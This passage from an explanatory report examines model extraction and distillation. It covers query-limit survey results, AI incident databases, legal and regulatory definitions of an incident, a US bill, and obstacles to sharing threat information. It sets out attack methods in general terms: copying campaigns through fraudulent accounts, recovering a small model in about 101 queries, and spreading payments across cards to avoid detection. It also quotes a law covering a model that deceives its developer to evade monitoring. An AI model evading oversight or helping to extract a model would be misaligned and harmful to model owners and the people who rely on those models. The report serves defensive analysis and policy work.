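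The mismatch protects some owners much more than others. An attacker who needed 100,000 queries could have sent them to about 17% of the models in the survey, nearly all of which had no query limit. An attacker who needed fewer than 100 could have sent them to at least 29% of the models, and perhaps as many as 44%. Attacks that need many queries therefore work against fewer models than the research literature might suggest, but about a third of the owners who allowed any queries had set no limit that would stop such attacks.

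A low query limit is not always enough either. About 27% of participants worked with inputs of 10 to 100 features, and anyone who receives exact probabilities from a logistic regression of that size can recover it with at most 101 queries. It is unclear how many models were exposed in this way, because the researchers dropped a planned question about whether services withheld confidence scores when it proved too specific for their sample. An attacker can also get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

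The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. They suggest that access may depend more on the business model or the type of application.

The survey has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and over three quarters of the participants' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. It measures how many models outsiders could have tried to copy in 2023, but not how many they copied or how companies offer their models in 2026.

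### A collection of 32 incidents

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, the same research group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected cases, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many of these happened because an organisation had not followed established security and privacy practices. For direct attacks on AI, the researchers suggest that controlling access may help, though they found little research on what works best.

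Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, cite the collection as evidence that attackers have reverse-engineered existing models, but they neither describe the cases nor say how many there are. The citation is therefore evidence that such cases occur, but it gives little indication of how common or serious they are. Grosse and colleagues similarly complain that published incidents in general leave out too much about the company and its application for anyone to study the attackers' motives properly.

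The collection is still unusual because it includes anonymous reports. A company that would never announce an attack may describe one to researchers who promise to keep the company's name out of the report. But other researchers can't easily check an anonymous case, or tell whether it also appears elsewhere under the company's name.

### Nine collections compared

Bieringer and colleagues compared this collection with eight others by number of entries on June 25, 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the largest. The AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) are non-profit projects, and MITRE is an American research organisation that also helps run the CVE system for software flaws.

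| Collection | Entries | Covers AI security? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 4,500 | Yes | Research papers, media |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Yes, and nothing else | Submissions |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | No, only other security flaws | Submissions |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | Yes | Research papers, media |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | No | Media |
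| AVID | 53 | Yes | Research papers, media |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 36 | Yes | Research papers, media, submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Yes | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Yes | Research papers, media |

The collections have more than 9,300 entries between them but record fewer separate attacks, because several collections cover the same events and many entries are about deepfakes, discrimination or accidents. Bieringer and colleagues say that the AI Risk Database, the only collection devoted to AI security, contains few incidents. Most of its 2,000 entries must therefore be something else, such as weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited.

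The larger general databases contain relatively little about security. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under failures and limitations of AI systems, and 219 under discrimination and toxicity. It lists 76 under "Privacy & Security", and attacks on AI systems can account for only part of these because the group also covers privacy.

### Searches for copied models

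Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six repositories in November 2023 for attacks on AI that had done real harm. They included the AI Incident Database, AVID, two other collections of AI cases, and two general lists of computer security problems. To count as fully relevant, an entry had to meet four conditions:

- A reliable report described a real event, as opposed to a hypothetical scenario or an unconfirmed allegation.
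- Someone deliberately exploited a weakness.
- The event caused demonstrable harm.
- The weakness was in the AI itself, and not in ordinary software around it.

They found six such incidents, and none involved a copied model. In one, internet users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting hateful messages. In another, fraudsters got past a facial recognition check in a Chinese tax system and made $77 million from false invoices. Another 27 incidents were partly relevant and eight were possibly relevant. The main themes were fooling identity checks, getting past filters, manipulating chatbots and hijacking machines such as cars.

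The search could easily have missed cases of model copying. Tuovinen and Halunen searched the two largest collections of AI cases for words that suggest malicious activity, such as "adversarial", "attack", "breach", "exploit" and "hack". A report about a company training on the outputs of a rival's model may contain none of these words. They examined every entry in AVID, but it had fewer than 50 at the time and some were badly edited. One entry contained only placeholder text, and another included details of a different case.

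The February 2026 accusations appear in the databases. Web searches for "distillation", "fraudulent accounts", "DeepSeek", "Moonshot", "MiniMax" and "OpenAI" return one relevant entry in the AI Incident Database and four in the OECD's monitor. These are minimum counts, since a web search doesn't cover every page of a database. The searches would also miss an entry about Alibaba, or about a small company whose fraud detector someone had copied.

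The entry in the first database, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1395*, covers all three February campaigns, and its title attributes the account to Anthropic, beginning "Anthropic Said". A related page, AI Incident Database's *MiniMax*, counts four reports about the incident and dates it February 23, the day Anthropic published its post. Anyone using these dates to study trends would be tracking when the accusation appeared, not when the copying took place. The page also lists MiniMax as a "deployer" in the incident, although the deployed model involved was Anthropic's.

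The OECD's entries are harder to count:

- OECD's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Mass Data Theft via Fake Accounts* (2026) covers the same three campaigns, again in one entry.
- OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), from April, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked together to detect copying. It concerns a response to copying and adds no new campaign.
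- OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), from July, concerns an accusation by the US government that Moonshot copied an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3. It also covers the alleged use of banned chips.
- OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) concerns a French company. A former employee alleged that Mistral had secretly distilled a model from DeepSeek and presented it as the product of its own reinforcement learning.

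The Mistral case is the only one of these that began with a former employee of the accused company, who may know how the company trained its model. The accusation was still unproven, and it concerned false claims about the model's origin as much as the copying.

The monitor's short descriptions are labelled "AI generated" and need checking against their sources. Anthropic reported "approximately 24,000" fraudulent accounts, but the OECD's entry gives the number as "over 24,000". The July entry states that Moonshot's actions "constitute intellectual property theft", although its first sentence presents them as alleged.

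The monitor's classifications can also depend on how a news article presents an event. OECD's *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Trains Model on Restricted Nvidia Chips* (2026), dated one day after the entry on Anthropic's accusations, mentions alleged "unauthorized data harvesting". The monitor classed that event as falling short of an AI incident because the article described no harm that had already happened. A count of incidents alone would therefore omit it, regardless of what DeepSeek had done.

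### One entry or several

Both databases put the three February campaigns into one entry, even though Anthropic attributed them to separate companies with different aims. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors often have to make such choices because some events go on for months without a clear beginning or end, and journalists may combine several into one story without the details needed to separate them. The AI Incident Database's editors have treated long-running disinformation campaigns similarly, with one entry for a broad operation and separate entries only for episodes that the press covered in enough detail.

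The editors have proposed a "variant" category for repeated events that share their causes with a known incident, involve the same AI systems and do similar harm. The February campaigns might fit, since all three used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Grouping them would keep the database manageable but hide that MiniMax's campaign was more than 80 times the size of DeepSeek's.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how much copying takes place. The OECD's four entries describe five alleged cases: the three February campaigns, the later accusation against Moonshot, and the one against Mistral. The AI Incident Database has one entry for three cases. The activity described in Anthropic's February post could equally be counted as 24,000 accounts or 16 million exchanges.

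### What the counts leave out

Most copying probably never reaches a database, because the owner has to notice it, decide to make it public, and attract the attention of a journalist or an editor. If outsiders copied 1,000 models in a year, one owner in ten noticed, and one in 20 of those owners said so publicly, only five cases would become public. If one company announced three of those cases together, a database might combine them into one entry, leaving three entries in total.

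These numbers are invented, but they show why a rise in entries is hard to interpret. If owners noticed twice as large a share of copying, public cases would double even if copying stayed at the same level. Tuovinen and Halunen found no copied models in 2023, and the databases had several cases by 2026. Copying may have become more common in between, but large AI companies had also built better detectors and become more willing to accuse competitors.

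The sample is also uneven because six of the nine collections use media reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a dispute between Anthropic and Alibaba than the copying of a regional bank's fraud detector. Anonymous surveys avoid this problem and some of the secrecy, but participants can report only what they noticed.

Research demonstrations inflate the counts of attacks. Most of the 27 partly relevant incidents that Tuovinen and Halunen found were demonstrations by people who meant no harm, filed in the same repositories as real attacks. Bieringer and colleagues deliberately include weaknesses found in security tests, since owners can learn from a flaw before anyone exploits it. That is sensible for prevention, but measuring how often attackers copy models requires separating demonstrations and tests from attacks. For example, an editor could file Sun and colleagues' study of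 phone apps as one entry, as 18 (one for each model recovered) or as 347 (one for each app affected), but none of these numbers would show how many attackers had taken a model.

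## Whether copying a model counts as a security incident

The number of copied models recorded in a database depends partly on which events its editors count as incidents. Security specialists, the OECD, the European Union and California define "incident" differently, and copying a model can meet one definition and fall far short of another.

### Four definitions

The cybersecurity definition is the broadest. Bieringer and colleagues take it from NIST's glossary, which defines an incident as anything that happens to a computer system or process and "actually or potentially jeopardizes" its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under an international standard they cite, information is confidential as long as no unauthorised person can obtain it. Nobody has to suffer a loss, and the word "potentially" means a failed attempt can count. For an AI security incident, Bieringer and colleagues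 also require that an attack caused the event.

The OECD's definition depends on harm. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which quotes it, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
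- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights"
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could cause such harm but has not yet. Bieringer and colleagues proposed a reporting form and based its definition of "AI security incident" on the OECD's. Their definition includes breaches of intellectual property law among the harms and also requires an attacker with malicious intent.

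The EU's AI Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the OECD's list, this definition does not mention intellectual property. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

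Two groups of companies must report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have at most 15 days, or ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure, under the article reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "without undue delay", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include the exfiltration of model weights, which the Code defines as accessing the weights or transferring them "from their secure storage".

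California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term has four meanings:

- Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates the model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
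- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and someone dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

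### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five events. For the first three, suppose the target is a frontier model whose developer has signed the EU Code. In the fourth, someone unpacks a model from a phone app to look for a way past the app's identity check. No one is killed or injured in any of the five.

| Event | Cybersecurity definition | OECD-based definition | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 |
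|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying campaign through fraudulent accounts | Yes, if the model's behaviour counts as confidential | Only if it broke intellectual property law or harmed property | Probably not | No |
| Research extraction with the owner's permission | No, but it reveals a vulnerability | No | No | No |
| Theft of a weights file | Yes | Yes | Yes under the Code, unclear under the Act alone | No, unless someone is killed or injured |
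| Model taken from a phone app | Yes if the owner protected it, otherwise doubtful | Possibly | No | No |
| Rival buys logged transcripts | Not for the model, perhaps for its users | Probably not | Probably not | No |

Bieringer and colleagues class copying a model without the owner's consent as an attack on confidentiality, so the campaign is an incident under the cybersecurity definition. The provider sent each answer to an account it had accepted, and a single answer is not secret, but the owner tries to keep the model's behaviour as a whole from competitors. 150 million answers may reveal that behaviour in detail, even though each one reveals very little. Anyone who thinks that only the weights are confidential would not count the campaign as an incident, unless its queries recovered some of the weights, as queries did in the attack on OpenAI's last layers.

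Under the OECD-based definition, copying a model counts as an incident if it breaches intellectual property law, which is unsettled for model outputs, or if lost sales count as harm to property.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit the campaign well. The Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, but the copied model performed as designed. The guidance treats harm to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the owner of a copied model still can. The guidance covers high-risk systems, but the same definition applies to general-purpose models. An owner could also argue that copying infringes a fundamental right, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. But the draft interprets this part of the definition narrowly, and its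 examples concern discrimination and mistaken identification. The campaign also does not fit the Code's definition of exfiltration, because the operator never reaches the place where the weights are stored.

California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes losses of more than $1 billion in property, which can be intangible and so might include the lost value of a copied model. The loss must result from a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control, so a copying campaign run by people does not qualify. If a frontier model opened false accounts and copied a rival model by itself, the developer might have to report it, provided that the conduct amounted to theft and the loss exceeded $1 billion.

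OpenAI had authorised Carlini's team to test its models, so no unauthorised person learned anything. The team found a vulnerability that others could have exploited before OpenAI changed its API. Without permission, the same extraction would be an incident under the cybersecurity definition, but not under the OECD-based one if the researchers meant no harm.

Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality and will usually break trade secret law, so it meets the first two definitions. Whether it counts as a serious incident under the EU rules is less certain than the Code's five-day reporting deadline suggests. The Act prevails where it and the Code define a term differently, and a theft may cause none of the four harms in the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. But if developers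 waited for one of those harms before reporting, the Code's reference to stolen weights would serve almost no purpose.

Under California's law, the developer does not have to report the theft unless it leads to a death or injury. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should hear about model theft even when it has harmed nobody. If developers report only mass casualties and enormous losses, they add little to what officials already know.

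If the owner of a phone app encrypts its model to keep users from reading it, breaking the encryption breaches confidentiality. An unencrypted model is hard to call confidential, because every customer receives a readable copy. Under the OECD-based definition, whether the copying counts as an incident depends on the person's intent and on whether unpacking the model broke the law. Models in phone apps are usually far too small for SB 53 or the Code to apply. The AI Act could apply later if an attacker used the model to fool a high-risk system and caused serious harm, but the provider would then report the harm, not the copying.

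The buyer of the transcripts never used the provider's service, and the original users sent ordinary queries. If an app sold its users' conversations without their consent, they lost confidentiality, so the sale may be an incident at the app. The buyer may have intended to copy the model, but it is unclear which intellectual property right the purchase would infringe. The sale might also violate users' data protection rights, which EU law treats as fundamental, but the violation would result from the seller's decision rather than a failure of an AI system.

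### Ordinary queries and missing bugs

The coordinated campaign is the incident, even if every query in it is legitimate. A common objection is that an operator copying Claude may ask for the same help with code as other customers and pay the same price. But security teams already treat some collections of ordinary requests as attacks. In a denial-of-service attack, each request for a web page may be harmless, but a million of them a second make the site unavailable.

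The comparison is weaker when a copier uses one account, gives its real name and pays its bills. A small company might do this to train a support chatbot, in breach of the provider's terms. It gets access without deceiving anyone, and the terms forbid only its later use of the answers. Misuse of permitted access can still breach confidentiality. A bank employee may look up customers' records for work, but the bank would treat it as a security incident if the employee copied them for a competitor. Those records were secret, however, whereas the provider was selling the model's answers. The small company is therefore better described as breaking a contract, unless it collects so many answers that it reproduces something the provider kept secret.

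A second objection is that a model can be copied without exploiting a bug. The attack on OpenAI's last layers depended on a combination of features that the company could change, and the copied Proofpoint filter received a CVE number because it exposed its scores. But distillation needs only the model's answers, which a provider cannot withhold without closing the service. Bieringer and colleagues note that AI weaknesses in general are largely independent of the particular model, so they do not fit a system built to list flaws in particular products.

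Copying a model can be a security incident even if it exploits no software flaw, though the absence of a flaw is a good reason not to issue a CVE number for every model that can be distilled. Companies routinely record a security incident when a fraudster tricks an employee into revealing a password, which may not exploit a software flaw either. The definition of a vulnerability also covers any exploitable weakness in a system or process, including a sign-up process that accepts thousands of false identities.

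### Harm that is commercial and delayed

Copying a model leaves the original working. The owner loses money only if customers switch to the copy or the owner has to cut prices. That loss may come months later and may be impossible to separate from the effects of ordinary competition. A definition of a security incident that requires harm would therefore wrongly exclude the copying when a report would be most useful. For example, Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so that model had not yet taken any sales from Anthropic.

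The OECD's vocabulary offers a partial solution. An editor could file a newly detected campaign as an AI hazard and reclassify it as an incident if harm follows. But someone would have to return to the entry, and the accused company would probably hold the necessary evidence. The cybersecurity definition avoids the problem because potential harm to confidentiality is enough to make an event an incident.

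A separate issue is whether anyone besides the model's owner needs to know about an extraction. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that extraction does not usually endanger average users, and this is probably right for most distillation. A person who asks Gemini for a recipe is no less safe because a rival is collecting Gemini's answers. This is a reason for governments not to require a public report of every breach of a provider's terms.

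There are exceptions. Copying an email filter or identity check puts the people it protects at risk. Operators who forward their customers' requests to the target model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, expose those customers' secrets. A copy without the original's safeguards could endanger people who have never used either model.

Google's remark is about typical extraction, so these exceptions do not contradict it. They show that the effect on users depends on what the model does and how the operator copied it, so an incident report should describe both.

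### Inferring intent

Bieringer and colleagues want reports of AI security incidents to record the attacker's intent, as half the experts they consulted suggested. Their definition of such an incident, based on the OECD's, requires malicious intent. Malicious intent is hard to establish in cases of copying, because a company testing several models on the same maths problems may send the same queries as a company copying one of them.

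An owner can infer intent from false identities, stolen payment cards or requests that contain distillation software. A false name is weaker evidence of copying than code that turns answers into training data, because a customer might use one only to get around a regional restriction. Even when the code makes the purpose clear, training a model is not malicious in itself, since a researcher may distil a model to study how well distillation works.

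The same difficulty arises with other computer intrusions. A security team that finds an unexplained login opens a case before it knows the visitor's motives, investigates, and closes the case if the visitor turns out to be an employee on holiday. A model's owner could do the same with suspected copying, as long as the record distinguishes what the owner observed from what it inferred. Intent matters more when a government wants to impose a penalty than when an owner wants to warn others about a pattern of traffic.

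### Two routes to the same result

Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can obtain a model by querying it or by copying its file. They argue that both routes have the same result and that practitioners do not distinguish between them. Someone who reports that a competitor "stole our model" may mean either.

How a model was copied determines what other owners can learn from the incident report. If an intruder copied the model file, other owners should check who can read their storage and whether they encrypt their weights. If someone copied the model by querying it, those measures would not have helped, and other owners should review their query limits and account checks. The two routes can also lead to different reporting duties, as under the EU Code.

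A stolen file is an exact copy of the model, while a distilled student only approximates it, so the copy may reveal which method an attacker used. A copy with the same weights must have come from the file or a later version of it, because queries alone have never recovered all the weights of a large language model. An approximate copy suggests querying but does not show who sent the queries, since someone who buys transcripts can train the same kind of student without sending any.

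Three widely used catalogues of attacks handle the distinction differently.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists "Extract AI Model" as a form of exfiltration through the interface that customers query, and has a separate entry for exfiltration by conventional hacking. It classifies the loss itself under an impact called "AI Intellectual Property Theft", so an analyst can record that two attacks used different routes but had the same result. ATLAS also has an entry for building a substitute model to prepare further attacks, so a single campaign may need several labels.

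In 2023, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "Model Theft" in its list for language-model applications. The entry covered both stolen weights and copying through queries. The 2025 list dropped that entry and put extraction through an API under "Unbounded Consumption", alongside attacks that exhaust a service or run up its owner's bills. This grouping makes sense for defenders, since query limits help against all of these attacks. It works less well for counting incidents, because someone who copies a model slowly may never use an unusual amount of computing power.

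NIST classifies attacks first by the attacker's objective and puts model extraction under privacy. An attack belongs in that category because of what the attacker wants to learn, whether or not the attempt succeeds or causes a loss.

None of the three catalogues defines when an event becomes an incident. ATLAS lists techniques that specialists regard as ways of attacking AI, but an authorised test may use the same techniques. An editor still needs a definition to decide whether a particular use belongs in an incident database.

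### One incident or millions

Bieringer and colleagues expect AI security incidents to be more frequent than conventional ones, partly because each query can be an attack. This reasoning fits inputs that trick a chatbot into revealing a password, where one query can do all the damage. It fits extraction less well, because a single query usually achieves almost nothing.

Anthropic's September accusation against Alibaba could be counted as over 151 million exchanges, two main pools of accounts or one alleged operator. Counting exchanges would make this one case outnumber all the entries in the nine collections combined by more than 16,000 to one. Counting accounts would make a campaign look smaller if its operator sent the same number of queries through fewer accounts.

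The campaign is a better unit because it corresponds to the attacker's purpose, but counting campaigns also requires rules. If a provider bans a pool of accounts and the operator moves to another the same afternoon, most people would call this one campaign. If the operator returns six months later to copy a new model, counting two campaigns seems more reasonable. If two companies share a pool of accounts, the provider has to separate their requests before it can count either campaign.

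The EU Code lets developers include several similar serious incidents in the report on the first one, provided that they meet the first report's deadlines. This keeps regulators from receiving thousands of nearly identical reports, but it doesn't settle how many incidents happened. A database could count each campaign as one incident and record the numbers of exchanges and accounts as measures of its size, so that readers could compare campaigns without mistaking a large one for several incidents.

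### What the law calls it

An event can break the law without being a security incident, and vice versa. The two categories overlap under the OECD-based definition, which includes breaches of intellectual property law. The table lists the main claims under US law.

| Claim | What the owner has to show | Where it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The copier accepted terms and broke them | Campaign through customer accounts | A buyer of transcripts may have accepted no terms |
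| Trade secret misappropriation | Someone obtained protected secret information by improper means | Stolen weights | Customers can see the answers |
| Computer misuse | Someone accessed a computer without authorisation | Stolen weights, stolen API keys | Many copiers have working accounts |
| Copyright infringement | Someone copied protected creative work | Software taken from a phone | Answers and weights may have no human author |
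| Fraud | Someone used deception to obtain money or property | Stolen cards, false identities | A model's answers may not count as property |

**Contract** is the simplest claim, because providers' terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. In November 2022, a federal judge ruled that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used false accounts. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), another federal judge dismissed claims over the mass collection of public posts, reasoning that X could not use its terms to create a private version of copyright. A model provider could face the same argument if it tried to control answers in which it held no copyright.

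Trade secret law clearly covers stolen files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The law applies less clearly to copying a model through queries. US law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, but it does treat misrepresentation as one. Someone who lies to get an account is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who gives a real name.

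The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a database of insurance prices. Anyone could request a quote on the company's website, but a hacker working for competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database, even though each quote was public. A provider could similarly argue that its model is secret even though individual answers are public. That argument is weaker because the quotes were entries in the database, whereas a model's answers are computed from its weights and do not directly contain any of them.

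**Computer misuse** depends on whether a person was allowed to access the system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because he was allowed to use the database. By that reasoning, a customer with a valid account does not violate the Act by training a model on the answers. The same reasoning does not cover someone who uses stolen API keys, because the provider never gave that person access. Returning after a ban may also count as misuse. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself, but that a company broke the law when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

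**Copyright** offers providers little protection for a model's answers. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, which many answers lack, and providers' terms have commonly given customers any rights in the output. Copyright can protect material that people wrote. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed copyright by training a competing legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points, and Ross appealed. A model's weights may also lack a human author, since a training program calculates them, but the software around a model in a phone app is ordinary copyrighted code.

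**Fraud** fits the methods Anthropic alleges better than it fits copying itself. Using stolen cards is fraud whatever the operator does with the answers. If the operator gives a false identity but pays with their own money, *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) helps prosecutors. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who lied to win painting work and then did the work, without requiring proof that he meant to cause a financial loss. Paying for queries would therefore not be a complete defence. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that the operator had obtained property, not just a service or information.

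None of these cases decided whether it is lawful to train one model on another's answers without permission. Ding's conviction concerned files, and the other cases are only analogies. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that hacking and trade secret laws are probably not enough to protect against industrial-scale extraction backed by a foreign state.

### The bill in Congress

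Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the US House of Representatives on April 15, 2026. The bill would deal with extraction directly. According to its official summary, it aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models. That purpose does not cover copying by an American competitor or distilling a Chinese model.

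The bill would require the government to assess foreign extraction attacks and publish a list of the attackers, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government could then impose sanctions on them or put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. These measures would avoid some of the difficulties of a lawsuit, since officials could use them against companies that American courts cannot easily reach. They would also make the definition of an extraction attack more important, because wrongly classifying a company's conduct as an attack could cut it off from American suppliers.

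The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants the bill narrowed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The concern is reasonable because researchers and copiers use many of the same techniques. Requiring the owner's permission would be one way to tell them apart, but it would let companies decide who may study their models.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security dates the committee's action to April 22, the day before the White House issued its own memorandum on distillation. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money. The Lobby's page lists passage by the full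 House as pending. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

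## Why these events are hard to report and share

A provider that discovers a copying campaign seldom has a legal duty to report it, so other providers usually learn of it only if the affected provider chooses to disclose it. Security specialists have had a system for sharing information about flaws in ordinary software since 1999. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) bases a reporting form for AI security incidents on that system, but much of the system does not apply to copied models.

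### How software flaws are shared

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo viewer runs hidden commands when it opens a specially made picture. The researcher writes privately to the viewer's maker and attaches such a picture so that its engineers can see the flaw. An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers assigns one to the flaw, to distinguish it from the viewer's other flaws. The engineers write a repair, and by custom the researcher keeps quiet for about 90 days while they work. The maker then publishes the CVE number, a description and a list of affected versions, and customers install the repaired version.

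Keeping a flaw private at first lets the maker repair it before criminals learn of it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's website, argues that when very few people know about a flaw, it is usually better to keep quiet until owners have repaired their systems. If attackers already know, secrecy protects nobody and defenders should spread the word.

Some kinds of model extraction fit this process. Carlini's team followed it when reporting an attack on the last layers of OpenAI's models to the company. The attack relied on two features that OpenAI could separate.

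### Where distillation breaks the process

A CVE entry lists a product and its vulnerable versions, but distillation works on any model whose answers customers can read, so no entry could list a safe version to install. A separate entry for each model would repeat the same sentence thousands of times, and a single entry for all of them would give security teams no information beyond what researchers have been publishing for a decade.

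Providers can't remove the weakness while they still sell the model's answers, so a private period before disclosure would have no natural end. It would also keep the weakness secret, which is what the maker of a flawed photo viewer wants, but a model provider wants to hide how it detected the campaign.

Reproducing the event is even harder. Engineers can open the researcher's picture on a spare computer without harming anyone, but to show that someone copied a model, a provider would have to repeat the copying or hand over queries and answers from its logs. Thirteen million of Claude's answers are evidence of a campaign, but anyone who receives them can also train a model on them. Outsiders also cannot check the precise extraction results for the GPT-3.5 models, because Carlini's team withheld the models' sizes.

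Outside researchers who find a new way to extract a model may have nobody to report it to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Among companies that took a position on model extraction, 90% counted it as in scope for reports, compared with 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Since at most 48 companies took a position, at most 43 of the 264, or about one in six, had told researchers that they wanted reports of extraction. Leaving extraction out of a policy can also matter legally, because these policies may give researchers some protection from prosecution.

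Better policies for outsiders who report problems to a model's owner would do little about copying campaigns, because the owner is often the first to know about a campaign. The people who need the warning are other owners, most of whom are its competitors.

### What holds owners back

Copiers can also read a public warning. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns. A copier who reads this can give each account its own card. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, a search for shared cards cut about 10,500 flagged accounts to 307, of which 97% were guilty. If the guilty accounts shared cards no more often than innocent ones, the same search would leave about ten innocent accounts and, on average, 0.5 guilty ones.

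Anthropic published general descriptions of its evidence and says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. These indicators go out of date quickly because the resellers replace each banned account with a new one.

Logs also contain other people's private requests. Resellers mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests, and Moonshot forwarded questions from people who thought they were using its own model. A provider could leave out the questions and share only account details, but these need protection too. For example, two providers could check whether the same payment cards appear on both services by putting each card number through a hash function, which turns it into a scrambled code, and comparing the codes. But a typical card number has 16 digits, of which at least the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check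 digit. Someone who knows the issuer has at most a billion numbers to try, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The providers would need to add a secret key to the calculation and find someone they both trusted to guard it.

*Mind the Gap* lists uncertain attribution as another obstacle. A software maker can publish a CVE entry without knowing whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and as Bieringer and colleagues note, the CVE system does not collect information about attackers. A provider that names the wrong company as the source of a campaign risks a lawsuit. It can leave the name out, as Google did, but other providers then need technical details to tell whether the same operator is using their services.

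According to *Mind the Gap*, security teams and AI teams also tend to leave reporting to each other. This can easily happen when a model is copied, because different people may hold different pieces of the evidence. Fraud staff see the stolen cards, the engineers who run the model see the repetitive queries, and the lawyers know what the terms forbid. If none of them thinks of the event as a break-in, the security team may never hear about it.

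Competition law is another concern when companies share information. An agreement between rivals to refuse the same customers can be illegal, as can an agreement on prices. If three providers closed a start-up's accounts because one of them suspected it of copying, the start-up might have grounds to sue, especially if the suspicion was mistaken. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that companies in the Frontier Model Forum were sharing only limited information about distillation because they were uncertain what antitrust guidance allowed.

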